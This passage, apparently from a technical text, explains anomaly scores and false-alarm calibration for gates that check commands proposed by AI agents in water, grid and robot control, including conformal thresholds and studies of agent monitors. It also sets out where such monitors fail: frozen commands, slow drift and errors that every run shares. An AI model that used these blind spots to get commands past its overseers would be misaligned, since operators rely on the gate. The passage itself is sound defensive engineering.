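$$D^2_{a\mid x} = (a-\hat a(x))^{\mathsf T} S^{-1}(a-\hat a(x)).$$

### When variables duplicate one another

A Mahalanobis distance over the 119 variables of the tissue-paper machine described earlier requires 7,140 variances and covariances. The covariance matrix must also have an inverse, and it has none if some variables exactly determine another. Real plants come close to this, for instance where two sensors sit on the same pipe. Tonini and colleagues therefore predicted each variable from all the others and removed the one with the largest variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a variable's variation that the others explain. They repeated this until every factor was below 5, which left 60 variables.

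Engineers can't use this procedure unchanged in a gate. If pump speed and demand had a correlation of 0.95, both would have a variance inflation factor of 10.3, and the procedure would delete one of them. The gate then couldn't detect a pump running fast at low demand, because that requires both variables. Engineers can avoid this by keeping every action variable and pruning only among the state variables.

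Principal component analysis combines duplicated variables instead of deleting them. It finds the directions along which the standardised data vary most and keeps the first few. Let the columns of $B$ be those directions and the diagonal matrix $\Pi$ hold the variance along each. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) gives the two usual scores:

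$$T^2 = z^{\mathsf T} B\,\Pi^{-1} B^{\mathsf T} z, \qquad \mathrm{SPE} = z^{\mathsf T}(I - BB^{\mathsf T})\,z.$$

$T^2$ grows when a familiar pattern is unusually strong, and the squared prediction error (SPE) grows when the values don't fit the pattern. A monitoring system typically raises an alarm if either exceeds its limit, as in *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025).

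At the pumping station, demand and pump speed mostly rise and fall together. The variance is 1.8 in that direction and only 0.2 in the direction in which they move apart. If the model keeps only the first direction, the fast pump at low demand has a $T^2$ of 0.003 and an SPE of 4.8, about 24 times the average for normal cases. The sound command on the holiday has a $T^2$ of 11.0 and an SPE of 0.245, which is close to average. Here SPE measures almost the same thing as the action part of the Mahalanobis distance. With a hundred sensors, the two measures no longer agree, because a faulty flow meter also raises SPE, whatever the agent proposes.

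Iturbe, Camacho and colleagues (2017), in *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions*, tested both scores on the Tennessee-Eastman process, a widely used simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 variables that the controllers set. They fitted the model to 30 normal runs. The alarm came almost at once when a simulated attacker closed a feed valve, but took almost an hour when the attacker froze the valve's command at its last value. The frozen value was normal when it was issued and presumably became wrong only as conditions in the plant changed.

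### Scores that learn the shape of the data

The Mahalanobis distance works best when normal operation forms a single elliptical cloud of data points. A station that runs one pump by night and two by day produces two clouds, and the empty space between them may lie close to the overall average. A command that falls in that space would then get a low score, even though nobody ever issued one like it.

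A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem. For a gate, it can find the $k$ reference cases whose states most resemble the current one, $N_k(x)$, and measure how far the proposal is from the closest of their actions:

$$s(x,a) = \min_{i \in N_k(x)} \lVert a - a_i \rVert.$$

This method needs plenty of cases near every state the plant will enter, and a sensible scale for each variable. With dozens of sensors, there may be no past state that resembles the current one in every respect. A single bad action left in the reference data makes similar actions look normal, so it is safer to measure the distance to the third or fifth closest action. The closest actions should come from different days so that they aren't near-copies of each other.

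An isolation forest uses random cuts instead of distances. It repeatedly picks a variable and a cut-off at random and splits the data there, until each case stands alone. Unusual cases tend to need fewer cuts. If $\bar h(z)$ is the average number of cuts for a case over many such trees, and $c(n)$ the number expected for $n$ cases, the score is

$$s(z) = 2^{-\bar h(z)/c(n)}.$$

The method is fast and works with modest amounts of data. But each cut involves only one variable, so the method can miss a wrong combination of two ordinary values when there are a hundred others.

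An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Engineers train it on normal data and use the reconstruction error as the score, $s(z) = \lVert z - g(z) \rVert^2$, where $g(z)$ is the reconstruction of the input $z$. An autoencoder can represent curved relationships and several operating regimes, but it needs more data and tuning. The method works only if the network reconstructs abnormal cases badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that some autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct even cases far from the normal data.

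Like an autoencoder, SPE can miss extreme values that fit the usual pattern. If demand and pump speed were both 50 standard deviations above average, they would fit the pattern exactly and SPE would be zero, while $T^2$ would be about 2,800. An autoencoder therefore needs a second check on how far its inputs lie from the reference data.

Extra complexity doesn't reliably improve detection. Tonini and colleagues compared their Mahalanobis method with nine others on eight public datasets, half of them from an internet company's servers. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. With the same rule for setting thresholds, their method averaged 0.67 with smoothing, and the best competitor averaged 0.52. However, they were testing their own method, and some competitors ran on fewer datasets. At least one result reported for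 the nearest-neighbour method must also be wrong, because an average precision of 0.143 is incompatible with a Matthews correlation of 0.959.

### Running the models more than once

Another possible score is the disagreement among several models, which Luo and colleagues used in their cooling controller. Such models tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where they are scarce. If $K$ models predict $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_K$ for the result of an action, with average $\bar y$, the score is

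$$\sigma(x,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat y_k - \bar y\bigr)^2}.$$

For a language-model agent, the gate can instead run the agent several times on the same inputs and measure how far the actual proposal lies from the average of the repeats. This needs no reference and catches slips that occur in one run but not in the others, such as a dropped decimal point.

An error that every run shares produces no disagreement. If a sensor reports an empty reservoir when it is full, all five runs will propose to fill it. Models trained on the same flawed records will also tend to make the same mistakes. The computation required grows with the number of runs, which matters little for a setpoint every 15 minutes but rules the method out for fast control with a large model.

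### Residuals from physical laws

Water that enters a reservoir either stays there or leaves. With a surface area $A$, a level change $\Delta h$ over the time $\Delta t$, and measured inflow and outflow $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$, the residual is

$$r = A\,\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta t} - (q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}).$$

A reservoir with a surface area of 2,000 square metres gains 200 cubic metres of water when its level rises 10 centimetres in an hour. If the flow meters show a gain of only 100 cubic metres in that hour, the residual is 100 cubic metres per hour, and either a reading or the assumed area is wrong. This check needs a few facts about the plant and enough clean data to establish how large the residual normally gets.

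A command is different from a reading. It is a choice, not a statement about the plant, so it can't contradict a physical law by itself. The agent can, however, state what it expects the command to do, and the gate can check that statement. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, use this idea in a system that checks messages between agents on a simulated power grid. One agent sets battery power and decides how much renewable generation to hold back. With each action $u$, it also has to state the highest voltage $X$ that it expects. The checker predicts the voltages from their estimated current values $v$, the change in power $\Delta p(u)$ that the action causes, and a matrix $S_p$ of the grid's sensitivities:

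$$\hat v = v + S_p\,\Delta p(u), \qquad r^X = X - \max_n \hat v_n.$$

A large $r^X$ means the agent has misjudged its own action, even if the action is harmless. A second residual measures how far $\hat v$ goes outside the permitted voltage range. Bahi and Masrur put volts and kilowatts on one scale by dividing each physical residual by 1.4826 times its median absolute deviation in clean data. This divisor equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data, but a few extreme values barely affect it.

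Tests of TwinGridShield with wrong line ratings showed that residuals are only as good as the physical model. Residuals can also miss bad commands, because many of them obey the laws of physics. For example, an agent that slowly drains a reservoir overnight and correctly predicts the result leaves no residual between its prediction and the model's.

### Scores over a time window

All these scores can miss an agent that is slightly wrong every time. If each proposed speed is one standard deviation above the usual speed for the current state, the action part of the Mahalanobis distance is 1.0, and the gate releases every command. Over 20 independent proposals, however, the average deviation is 4.5 times its standard error. Successive proposals are rarely independent, so in practice the evidence accumulates more slowly.

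A cumulative sum is a standard way to collect such evidence. With $e_t$ for the deviation of proposal $t$ in standard deviations and $b$ for a small allowance,

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t - b).$$

With an allowance of 0.5, the sum for the constant error above reaches a limit of 5 after ten proposals. A second sum can be used to detect speeds that are too low.

Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, compare the whole distribution of recent residuals with the normal one. Their model predicts each sensor reading from the plant's previous state and commands. From the latest 60 prediction errors they calculate the average $\hat\mu$ and the covariance $\hat\Sigma$. With the normal covariance $\Sigma$ and $p$ sensors, the score is

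$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\left[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma) - p + \hat\mu^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu + \ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\det\hat\Sigma}\right].$$

The term with $\hat\mu$ is a squared Mahalanobis distance for the average error. The other terms respond to changes in the errors' variances and covariances.

The score was tested on recorded attacks from two water testbeds, after being fitted to seven days of normal operation from one and 14 from the other. On the water-treatment data it had a detection rate of 77%, against 53% for a principal-component model, which scores each moment separately and missed gradual attacks. During one slow attack that lasted more than eight minutes, the new score raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds and a much larger neural network after 88. Over the whole dataset, its F1 score was only slightly higher than that network's, at 0.832 against 0.825.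 On the water-distribution data the detection rate was only about 50%.

A monitoring system can wait for more evidence, but a gate has to decide before it releases a command. Iturbe and colleagues raised an alarm only after three consecutive readings exceeded the limit, which delayed the alarm by just a few seconds because readings arrived every 1.75 seconds. A gate that applied the same rule to a setpoint issued every five minutes would release two bad commands before it held one back. It therefore makes sense to decide whether to hold a proposal from its own score, and to use a score over a window of recent proposals to warn that the agent has started to drift. The window should restart after a legitimate change, such as a pump start, so that it doesn't mix two kinds of operation.

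### How the scores compared on a simulated grid

Bahi and Masrur compared most of these families on a simulated rural 20-kilovolt feeder, a local branch of the power grid. The feeder had 97 buses, 45.7 megawatts of adjustable renewable generation and 27.5 megawatt-hours of storage. Without control, at least one voltage was out of range in 31% of the 15-minute steps.

Three agents worked in a chain. A forecaster predicted the load and the available renewable power at every bus. An estimator worked out the voltages from the forecast and a limited number of meter readings. A dispatcher, a small language model trained from scratch for this task, then set the storage and held back generation in each of six zones.

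The researchers injected eight types of error into the agents' messages, including invented values, wrong units, reversed signs, old messages sent again, values swapped between two locations, slow drifts, and stated expectations that didn't match the action. Each error lasted one to four steps, and the later agents in the chain worked with the corrupted values.

The table gives the average precision over 52 test days. All messages are ranked by score, and for each real error, precision is the share of real errors among the messages from the top of the ranking down to that point. The average of these shares is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.04 for a random one, since 3.7% of the messages contained errors.

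| Method | All messages | Forecasts | Voltage estimates | Dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 |
| Repeated models | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Repeated models, given the error tolerances | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| Plausibility rules | 0.742 | 0.673 | 0.839 | 0.739 |
| Classical grid-state estimation | 0.576 | 0.357 | 0.874 | 0.605 |
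| Isolation forest | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.685 | 0.436 |
| Power-flow simulation, which didn't check forecasts | 0.458 | 0.051 | 0.870 | 0.662 |

GridAnchor feeds physical residuals into a neural network that scores every value in the messages. Its overall lead over the autoencoder is not statistically significant, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.014 to 0.032) includes zero. The interval also includes zero when GridAnchor is compared with the repeated-model check that had the tolerances, which are the sizes below which a deviation didn't count as an error.

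That check performed much better when it was given the tolerances. Without them, and with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, every false alarm was a message that the injection had altered by less than the tolerance, so the check had detected a real change that was too small to matter. An operator may improve a gate more cheaply by specifying how large an error must be before it matters than by buying a better model.

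The dispatch column is the most relevant to a gate, since those messages contain the actions. GridAnchor reached 0.905 there, against 0.739 for the best of the six baselines, a set of plausibility rules. An autoencoder that also had the tolerances reached 0.753. Neither the autoencoder nor the repeated runs include a physical model of how an action affects the voltages. Repeating the dispatcher also reproduces any mistake caused by a wrong forecast. In a single run of the experiment, removing the physical residuals lowered GridAnchor's overall result from 0.875 to 0.773, so they account for a good part of its performance.

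GridAnchor had an advantage over a gate fitted only to normal operation, because it learned from thousands of simulated errors of the same eight types. When Bahi and Masrur trained it without any errors, its average precision was 0.363. A utility therefore can't train this design on clean records alone, though the score isn't a fair rating of gates in general, since the network was designed to learn from examples of errors. Leaving one error type at a time out of the training did little harm for six of the eight. All the results come from simulation, and a large language model may make different mistakes from a small model trained for a single task.

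### Scores for actions in robotics and reinforcement learning

Two recent scores from outside infrastructure explicitly account for the action. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores a robot's proposed movement, given the current camera image, before the robot carries it out. This is close to the $p(a \mid x)$ that a plant's gate needs, except that $x$ is an image instead of sensor readings.

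They train a flow model on recordings of expert movements. The model learns to turn random noise into a movement that suits the image, step by step, by predicting a velocity $v_\theta$ at each time from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished movement). In its simplest form, the score takes one step backwards from the proposed movement $a$ in view of image $I$ and measures the size of the result:

$$s(a; I) = \lVert a - v_\theta(a, 1 \mid I) \rVert^2.$$

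An expert-like movement should lead back to ordinary noise, while an odd one should end up further out.

In three simulated tasks, the researchers altered movements in known ways and set the threshold so that the gate flagged only 0.3% of unaltered movements. The gate detected every movement with added noise, 93% of those scaled by a constant factor, 76% of those with a constant offset, and only 34% of those that repeated the previous movement. Sun and colleagues point out that a repeated movement can still suit the situation, so some of the misses would have been harmless. But the result resembles the frozen valve command at the simulated chemical plant, so a utility should test its gate on repeated commands in particular.

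The flow model also has no information about the robot's goal, so a skilful movement towards the wrong object can get a normal score. Similarly, an agent at a waterworks could misread its instructions and still get a normal score if it ran the pumps in the usual way.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, score what happens after an action. A model learns how likely each next state $s_{t+1}$ is after state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. The basic score is

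$$-\log q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

which becomes large when the system responds in an unexpected way. The researchers compare it with its normal value at that point in the run and average the result over 20 steps. Their full method adds a second model that runs backwards in time, but this brought no measurable benefit, and they recommend the simpler version.

The study compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, walking robots and a video game. Each detector was scored by the chance that it rates a faulty moment higher than a normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The full method scored 0.958, and a version that did not use the action scored 0.949. Averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the score for medium-sized faults from 0.929 to 0.969, but increased the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

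The small gain from including the action is weak evidence against scoring actions given the state. The faults were in sensors and actuators, not in the agents' choices, and the agents nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so the action added little information. The team also tested a Mahalanobis distance over state and action together, which doesn't need a future reading. It scored 0.862, compared with 0.827 for the distance over the state alone.

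The transition score depends on the next state, so a utility can't use it to decide whether to release a command. The utility could instead compute it after the gate releases each command, to check whether the plant responds as it did in the past. An unexpected response to an ordinary command would point to a stuck valve, a faulty sensor or an outdated model.

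## Setting the threshold for a fixed false-alarm rate

It is sensible to base the threshold on how many false alarms the plant's operators will accept in a day or a month. An agent that proposes one action every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day. If nearly all of them are acceptable, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives about 2.9 false alarms a day. If the operators will accept only one a month, the rate has to be 1 in 8,640, or about 0.012%. At that rate, a utility with 20 such plants would still get a false alarm every day and a half on average.

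The right false-alarm rate depends on how much harm a hold does. Keeping a pump at its last accepted speed for another five minutes rarely does harm, so its operators might tolerate a hold every day. But if each hold interrupts a chemical batch, one a month may be too many.

In the formulas below, $\alpha$ is the nominal false-alarm rate. The measured results come from simulations and from monitors of software agents that do office or web tasks, not from a gate in a working plant. No test used a target false-alarm rate below 1%.

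### A threshold from a theoretical distribution

The 1% limit of 6.63 given earlier for the action part of the Mahalanobis distance comes from a chi-square distribution. This assumes that the action's deviations are normally distributed. For one alarm a month, the limit is 14.9. This method needs no calibration set and works for any rate, however small.

The weakness of this method is that it assumes the shape of the distribution, and a small error in that shape distorts the false-alarm rate more at higher thresholds. Suppose the deviations follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve but produces more extreme values. With the same variance, the 6.63 threshold flags 2.1% of acceptable actions, about twice the target. The 14.9 threshold flags 0.42%, or 36 false alarms a month instead of one.

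A theoretical threshold can also produce fewer false alarms than intended. Bahi and Masrur tested classical grid-state estimation on their simulated feeder with a chi-square threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, and the actual rate was 0.9%. The threshold was higher than it needed to be, so the gate also releases bad actions that a true 5% rate would have caught, though operators might welcome the fewer false alarms. A theoretical threshold is reasonable for the first weeks of a trial, before there are enough scores to replace it.

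### A threshold from the recorded scores

An alternative is to sort the calibration scores and set the threshold so that a fraction $\alpha$ of them exceed it. This empirical quantile requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

This threshold is slightly too low, though, and the bias matters when the calibration set is small. With 99 calibration cases and a 1% target, one score lies above the threshold. A new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and two of those places are above the threshold, so the actual false-alarm rate averages 2%. With 1,000 cases and ten scores above the threshold, it averages 1.1%.

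A larger problem is that the data run out. Nobody can read off the score that one action in 8,640 exceeds from a set of 2,000. Extreme-value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level $u$ roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale $\beta$ and a shape $\xi$. If $N_u$ of the $n$ calibration scores exceed $u$, the threshold is

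$$\tau = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha n}{N_u}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right].$$

A larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail. Suppose 100 of 2,000 scores exceed $u$ and the fit gives $\xi = 0.1$. The threshold for one alarm a month is then $8.3\beta$ above $u$. But with only 100 scores in the tail, $\xi$ has a standard error of about 0.11. The threshold would be $4.5\beta$ above $u$ if $\xi$ were $-0.1$, and $17\beta$ above $u$ if $\xi$ were 0.3. The formula always produces a threshold, so it is easy to overlook how little data the threshold is based on.

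### The conformal p-value

A conformal p-value corrects the bias of the empirical quantile and comes with a proof. It ranks the new score $s$ among the calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

The symbol # denotes the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one. The gate flags the action if $p \le \alpha$. The command to run pump 2 at 92% at 02:40 scored 4.1. If six of 1,000 calibration scores were 4.1 or higher, its p-value would be 7/1,001, or 0.7%. A gate set to 1% would flag the command, but one set to one alarm a month would release it. The p-value is roughly the share of acceptable commands that score at least this high, not the probability that this command is acceptable.

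If the calibration scores and the score of a new acceptable action are exchangeable, the gate flags that action with probability at most $\alpha$. This is true for any distribution of scores and any size of calibration set. The proof, which Bahi and Masrur also use, needs only ranks:

1. Pool the new score with the $n$ calibration scores. Give each of the $n+1$ scores a rank, which is the number of scores in the pool that are at least as large as it, including itself. The p-value is the new score's rank divided by $n+1$.
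2. Let $m$ be $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down. The gate flags the new action exactly when its rank is $m$ or less.
3. In any pool, at most $m$ scores have a rank of $m$ or less. To see this, line the scores up from largest to smallest. The score in position $m+1$ has at least $m+1$ scores as large as itself, and so does every score after it.
4. Exchangeability makes each of the $n+1$ scores equally likely to have a rank of $m$ or less. These equal probabilities add up to the expected number of such scores, which is at most $m$. Each probability is therefore at most $m/(n+1)$, so

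$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \frac{m}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Without ties, exactly $m$ scores have such a rank, and the probability is $m/(n+1)$. This falls short of the target by less than $1/(n+1)$, so the gate isn't overly conservative either.

The proof requires engineers to settle the scoring formula before they look at the calibration set. It also doesn't show that the gate will detect bad actions. A gate that gave every action a random score would have exactly the right false-alarm rate, but if that rate were set to 1%, the gate would catch only 1% of the bad actions.

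On steps without an injected error, GridAnchor, Bahi and Masrur's checker for agents' messages, flagged 1.17%, 5.07% and 9.96% of the correct values at nominal false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. A cut-off on the neural network's own output probability, also set for a 5% rate, flagged none. The test conditions were favourable for conformal p-values because each 28-day block of the year supplied both calibration days and test days, so both sets covered every season.

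In steps that contained an injected error, GridAnchor flagged 16.74% of the correct values, well above the nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Its physical residuals connect neighbouring values, so one wrong voltage makes correct ones look inconsistent. Those correct values are no longer exchangeable with calibration cases from clean steps. A utility that calibrates on clean data can control how often the gate interrupts normal operation, but it can't count on the flags to locate a fault precisely.

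### How many calibration cases it takes

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, for a score above everything in the calibration set. The gate can therefore flag something only if

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

A 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 cases, and one false alarm a month requires at least 8,639, which is 30 days of proposals. With exactly 8,639 cases, the gate flags only actions that score higher than all of them, and with fewer it flags nothing.

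Even with enough cases, the false-alarm rate matches the target only on average over many possible calibration sets, and a plant has just one. With 1,000 cases and a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If the cases are independent, the realised rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 991. In 90% of calibrations it lies between about 0.54% and 1.57%, or 1.6 to 4.5 false alarms a day. The bare minimum of 8,639 cases gives a far less precise rate, with a 90% range from about one false alarm in 19 months to about three a month.

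How close the realised false-alarm rate comes to the target depends mainly on how many calibration scores lie in the tail. The last column of the table gives the number of calibration cases needed for the threshold to be the tenth-highest score, as in the 1% example. With that many cases, the realised rate is between roughly half and 1.6 times the target in 90% of calibrations.

| Nominal rate | False alarms at 288 actions a day | Minimum number of cases | Cases for a threshold at the tenth-highest score |
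|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 a day | 19 | 199 |
| 1% | 2.9 a day | 99 | 999 |
| 0.1% | 2 a week | 999 | 9,999 |
| 0.012% | 1 a month | 8,639 | 86,399 |

The last entry equals 300 days of proposals. A utility that wants one alarm a month will probably have to start with a higher alarm rate and raise the threshold as acceptable cases accumulate.

Some operators may want assurance about the one threshold they have, rather than about the average. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, provide this for a monitor of agents that operate a desktop computer. They use a procedure called Learn-then-Test. It begins with a threshold so high that hardly any calibration case exceeds it, then lowers the threshold step by step. At each step it counts the flagged cases, $r$, and accepts the threshold only if so few flags would be unlikely at a true rate of $\alpha$:

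$$\sum_{j=0}^{r} \binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta.$$

The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails this test and keeps the last one that passed. With $\delta = 5\%$, the true rate is at most $\alpha$ in at least 95% of calibrations. This guarantee requires a higher threshold than the conformal rule does. With 1,000 cases and a 1% target, at most four calibration scores can lie above the threshold, compared with nine under the conformal rule, so the average false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. Certifying a rate of one alarm a month would require 25,882 cases, or about 90 days of data, with no flags.

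CURA tracks signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and phrases like "going in circles", in a cumulative sum. A false alarm is any alarm during a run that ends in success. The agent attempted 361 tasks and succeeded in 290. With false-alarm budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%, the actual false-alarm rates were 2.4%, 6.6% and 15.9%, and CURA detected 28%, 42% and 61% of the failed runs. The researchers also split the successful runs at random 200 times and measured the rate on runs not used for fitting or calibration. The rate exceeded the budget in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits, close to the 5% that the certificate permits. The certificate covers only runs like those in the calibration set, and the false-alarm rate tripled when a stronger model took over the planning.

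### Correlated actions and rates per run

An agent's successive proposals resemble one another, and so do their scores. At five-minute intervals, 1,000 calibration cases cover only three and a half days. If a burst main keeps the score high for an hour, it contributes 12 consecutive cases, which could include all ten of the highest scores. The range of 0.54% to 1.57% then understates the uncertainty, because it was calculated as if the cases were independent. The spaced blocks of days described earlier reduce this problem.

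False alarms also bunch together, so an average of 2.9 a day could consist of a dozen consecutive alarms every four days. Operators might prefer this to isolated alarms, since they would have one situation to look into, but it makes the rate per action a poor measure of their workload.

Chen (2026), in *AEGIS*, faced this problem with a simulated robot arm. A small model controls the arm, and a detector scores the model's internal signals for signs that the run will fail. If the score crosses a threshold, a larger model takes over. Chen set the threshold using the conformal rule with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% per step. Because the steps of a run are correlated and the threshold varies over the run, Chen claims no guarantee for whole runs and treats the 10% as a target to check. The larger model still rescued 10.1% of the runs that the small model would have lost, compared with 5.1%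 when it gave the same amount of help at random times.

The larger model was in control for 38% of the steps. This share isn't a false-alarm rate, because the small model would have failed in 646 of the 700 runs and each takeover lasted at least 30 steps. But it shows that an operator can't predict from a per-step rate alone how much of the time the plant will spend in its fallback. At a waterworks with a 1% false-alarm rate, a fallback that lasted an hour after every alarm would be active about a tenth of the time.

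Even a low false-alarm rate per action can produce false alarms on most days. With 288 independent actions a day and a 1% rate per action, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 94%. Engineers can control the daily chance directly by calibrating the threshold on whole days or whole runs instead of single actions.

*Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) does this for simulated nuclear accidents. The system it describes, SCOPE, recognises four known types of accident and flags any run that fits none of them. "Normal" here therefore means a familiar accident. Each run gets a single score, the highest that any time window in it reaches:

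$$S_{\text{run}} = \max_t s_t.$$

The calibration set consists of these run scores. The proof now requires only that the runs be exchangeable, so the windows within a run can depend on one another in any way.

The method also divides the target rate by a safety margin, in case new runs differ somewhat from the calibration runs. The margin averaged 1.52. For targets of 5% and 10%, SCOPE flagged 3.8% and 6.2% of the known accidents. At a target of 1%, the margin lowered the working rate to about 0.66%, which requires 151 calibration runs. (The paper gives 222, which fits a margin of 2.22.) Only 142 runs were available, so the threshold was infinite and SCOPE flagged nothing. Without the margin, 142 runs were enough for the 1% target, and SCOPE flagged 1.0% of the known accidents and 63% of the unknown ones.

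A waterworks could do the same with days. If it accepts one day with false alarms a month, it needs at least 29 calibration days. That is almost the same length of record as 8,639 single actions, but actions within a day no longer have to be exchangeable. With the 72 calibration days from the earlier 30-day cycle, the threshold would be the second-highest daily maximum. The realised rate would average one false-alarm day in 36, with a 90% range from one in 200 to one in 16. Whole-day calibration doesn't limit the number of alarms on a false-alarm day, and weekends or seasons can still make some days systematically different.

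### Tied scores

Tied scores don't invalidate the conformal bound, but they can push the realised false-alarm rate far below the target. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *PrefixGuard*, which monitors software agents and estimates after each step whether the run will fail. One version of the monitor is an automaton, a small map of states with a fixed risk for each, so a person can trace how a run reached an alert. The researchers trained 48 automata directly on agents' records and set each threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate per run. On the test runs, 25 of the 48 never raised an alert.

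The cause is easiest to see in automata that the same researchers built by another method for web-browsing tasks. Of the 136 successful calibration runs, at most 12 could score above the threshold. But between 15 and 62 of them, depending on the automaton, reached the state with the highest risk and so tied for the top score. Any threshold would flag either all of these tied runs or none, and flagging all of them would have broken the 10% limit on false alarms.

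On another benchmark, adding states reduced the number of silent automata from 13 of 24, with about a dozen states each, to one of 24, with roughly 80 to 170 states each, but the accuracy of the risk ranking barely changed.

Their main monitor is a neural network whose scores hardly ever tie. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, its actual false-alarm rate was 10.8% to 13.1% against a target of 10%, depending on how far ahead it had to predict. All 18 networks trained for that benchmark exceeded the target, but they shared the same calibration and test runs, so this is closer to one unlucky draw than to 18 separate ones.

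A plant's gate has the same weakness if its score counts broken rules or if a pump has only four speed settings. Engineers can add a second, continuous score to separate the tied cases. They can also break ties at random, with $U$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s\} + U\,(1 + \#\{i : s_i = s\})}{n+1}.$$

This restores the exact rate, but the gate may then release a command at 14:00 and hold back an identical one at 14:05 under the same conditions, which an operator would find hard to accept.

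Rounding can also create ties. Huang and colleagues first compared scores using too few digits to distinguish the threshold from the calibration score just below it. Tied scores counted as alarms, which inflated the false-alarm rates of several automata until the researchers repeated the comparison with more digits.

### Several tests for one action

An agent may set 20 pumps and valves in a single proposal, and the gate may test each value separately. If the tests are independent and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. The simple correction is to divide the rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.05% each. This works even when the tests are correlated, but the gate then flags a value only if its p-value is very low.

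The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict when several values look odd at once. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{\gamma\, i}{m}.$$

The gate then flags the $i$ values with the smallest p-values. With 20 tests and a level $\gamma$ of 10%, the limits are 0.5%, 1.0%, 1.5%, 2.0% and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.2%, 0.8%, 1.3% and 4%, and no larger one meets its limit, the procedure flags three values. Using a limit of 0.5% (10% divided by 20) for every test would have flagged only one.

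The level $\gamma$ limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false, which is different from a false-alarm rate. When all 20 values are acceptable, every flag is false, so $\gamma$ limits the chance of any flag at all. A gate that holds back the whole proposal after a single flag should therefore set $\gamma$ to the false-alarm rate per proposal that the plant can tolerate. With 288 acceptable proposals a day, a level of 10% allows up to 29 needless holds a day on average.

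GridAnchor applies the procedure at a level of 10% to roughly 300 values in every 15-minute step. The actual share of false flags was 10.7% on steps without an injected error, 46.8% on steps with one, and 18.1% overall. In a single run, Bahi and Masrur also tested each value at 10% without the procedure, and 98.4% of the flags were false. With 300 tests, about 30 correct values exceed the limit in every step and far outnumber the few real errors.

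The procedure's proof assumes that the values in one step are independent given the calibration data. Bahi and Masrur call this an idealisation because the same physics governs all the values. Values neighbouring a wrong one account for much of the 46.8%.

Multiple tests also require more calibration data. With 300 tests and a 10% level, the first limit is 1 in 3,000, so the gate can flag a single bad value on its own only if it has at least 2,999 calibration cases for that kind of value. At a 1% level, it needs at least 29,999.

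### A threshold for each kind of action

A shared threshold can produce the right false-alarm rate on average while the rate varies widely between kinds of action. Bahi and Masrur sort the values into six classes, such as load forecasts, voltage estimates and storage commands, and rank each new score only against calibration scores from its own class. At a nominal rate of 5%, a single calibration set for all classes gave an overall rate of 5.00%, but the rates within classes ranged from 0.6% to 26.0%. With separate sets, they ranged from 4.8% to 7.7%.

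If a plant uses one threshold for all command types, the gate could hold back one in four valve commands but almost no pump commands. Engineers would see this in the log only if they broke down the false alarms by command type. False-alarm rates can differ just as much between operating regimes, since scores are usually higher during start-up than on a quiet night.

The conformal proof applies within each class, provided that engineers define the classes in advance and the gate can identify which one applies before it decides. Each class needs its own minimum of $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases. A plant that starts up once a month has 12 start-ups after a year. Even if it used them all for calibration, the lowest false-alarm rate it could set per start-up would be 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

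Chen's plan for the robot arm sensibly sets a separate threshold for each level of task difficulty if there are enough data, and otherwise uses a shared threshold with an explicit warning that the false-alarm rate may differ between levels. For rare operations such as start-up, a utility could also drop the statistical threshold and have an operator approve every command, since twelve approvals a year are little work.

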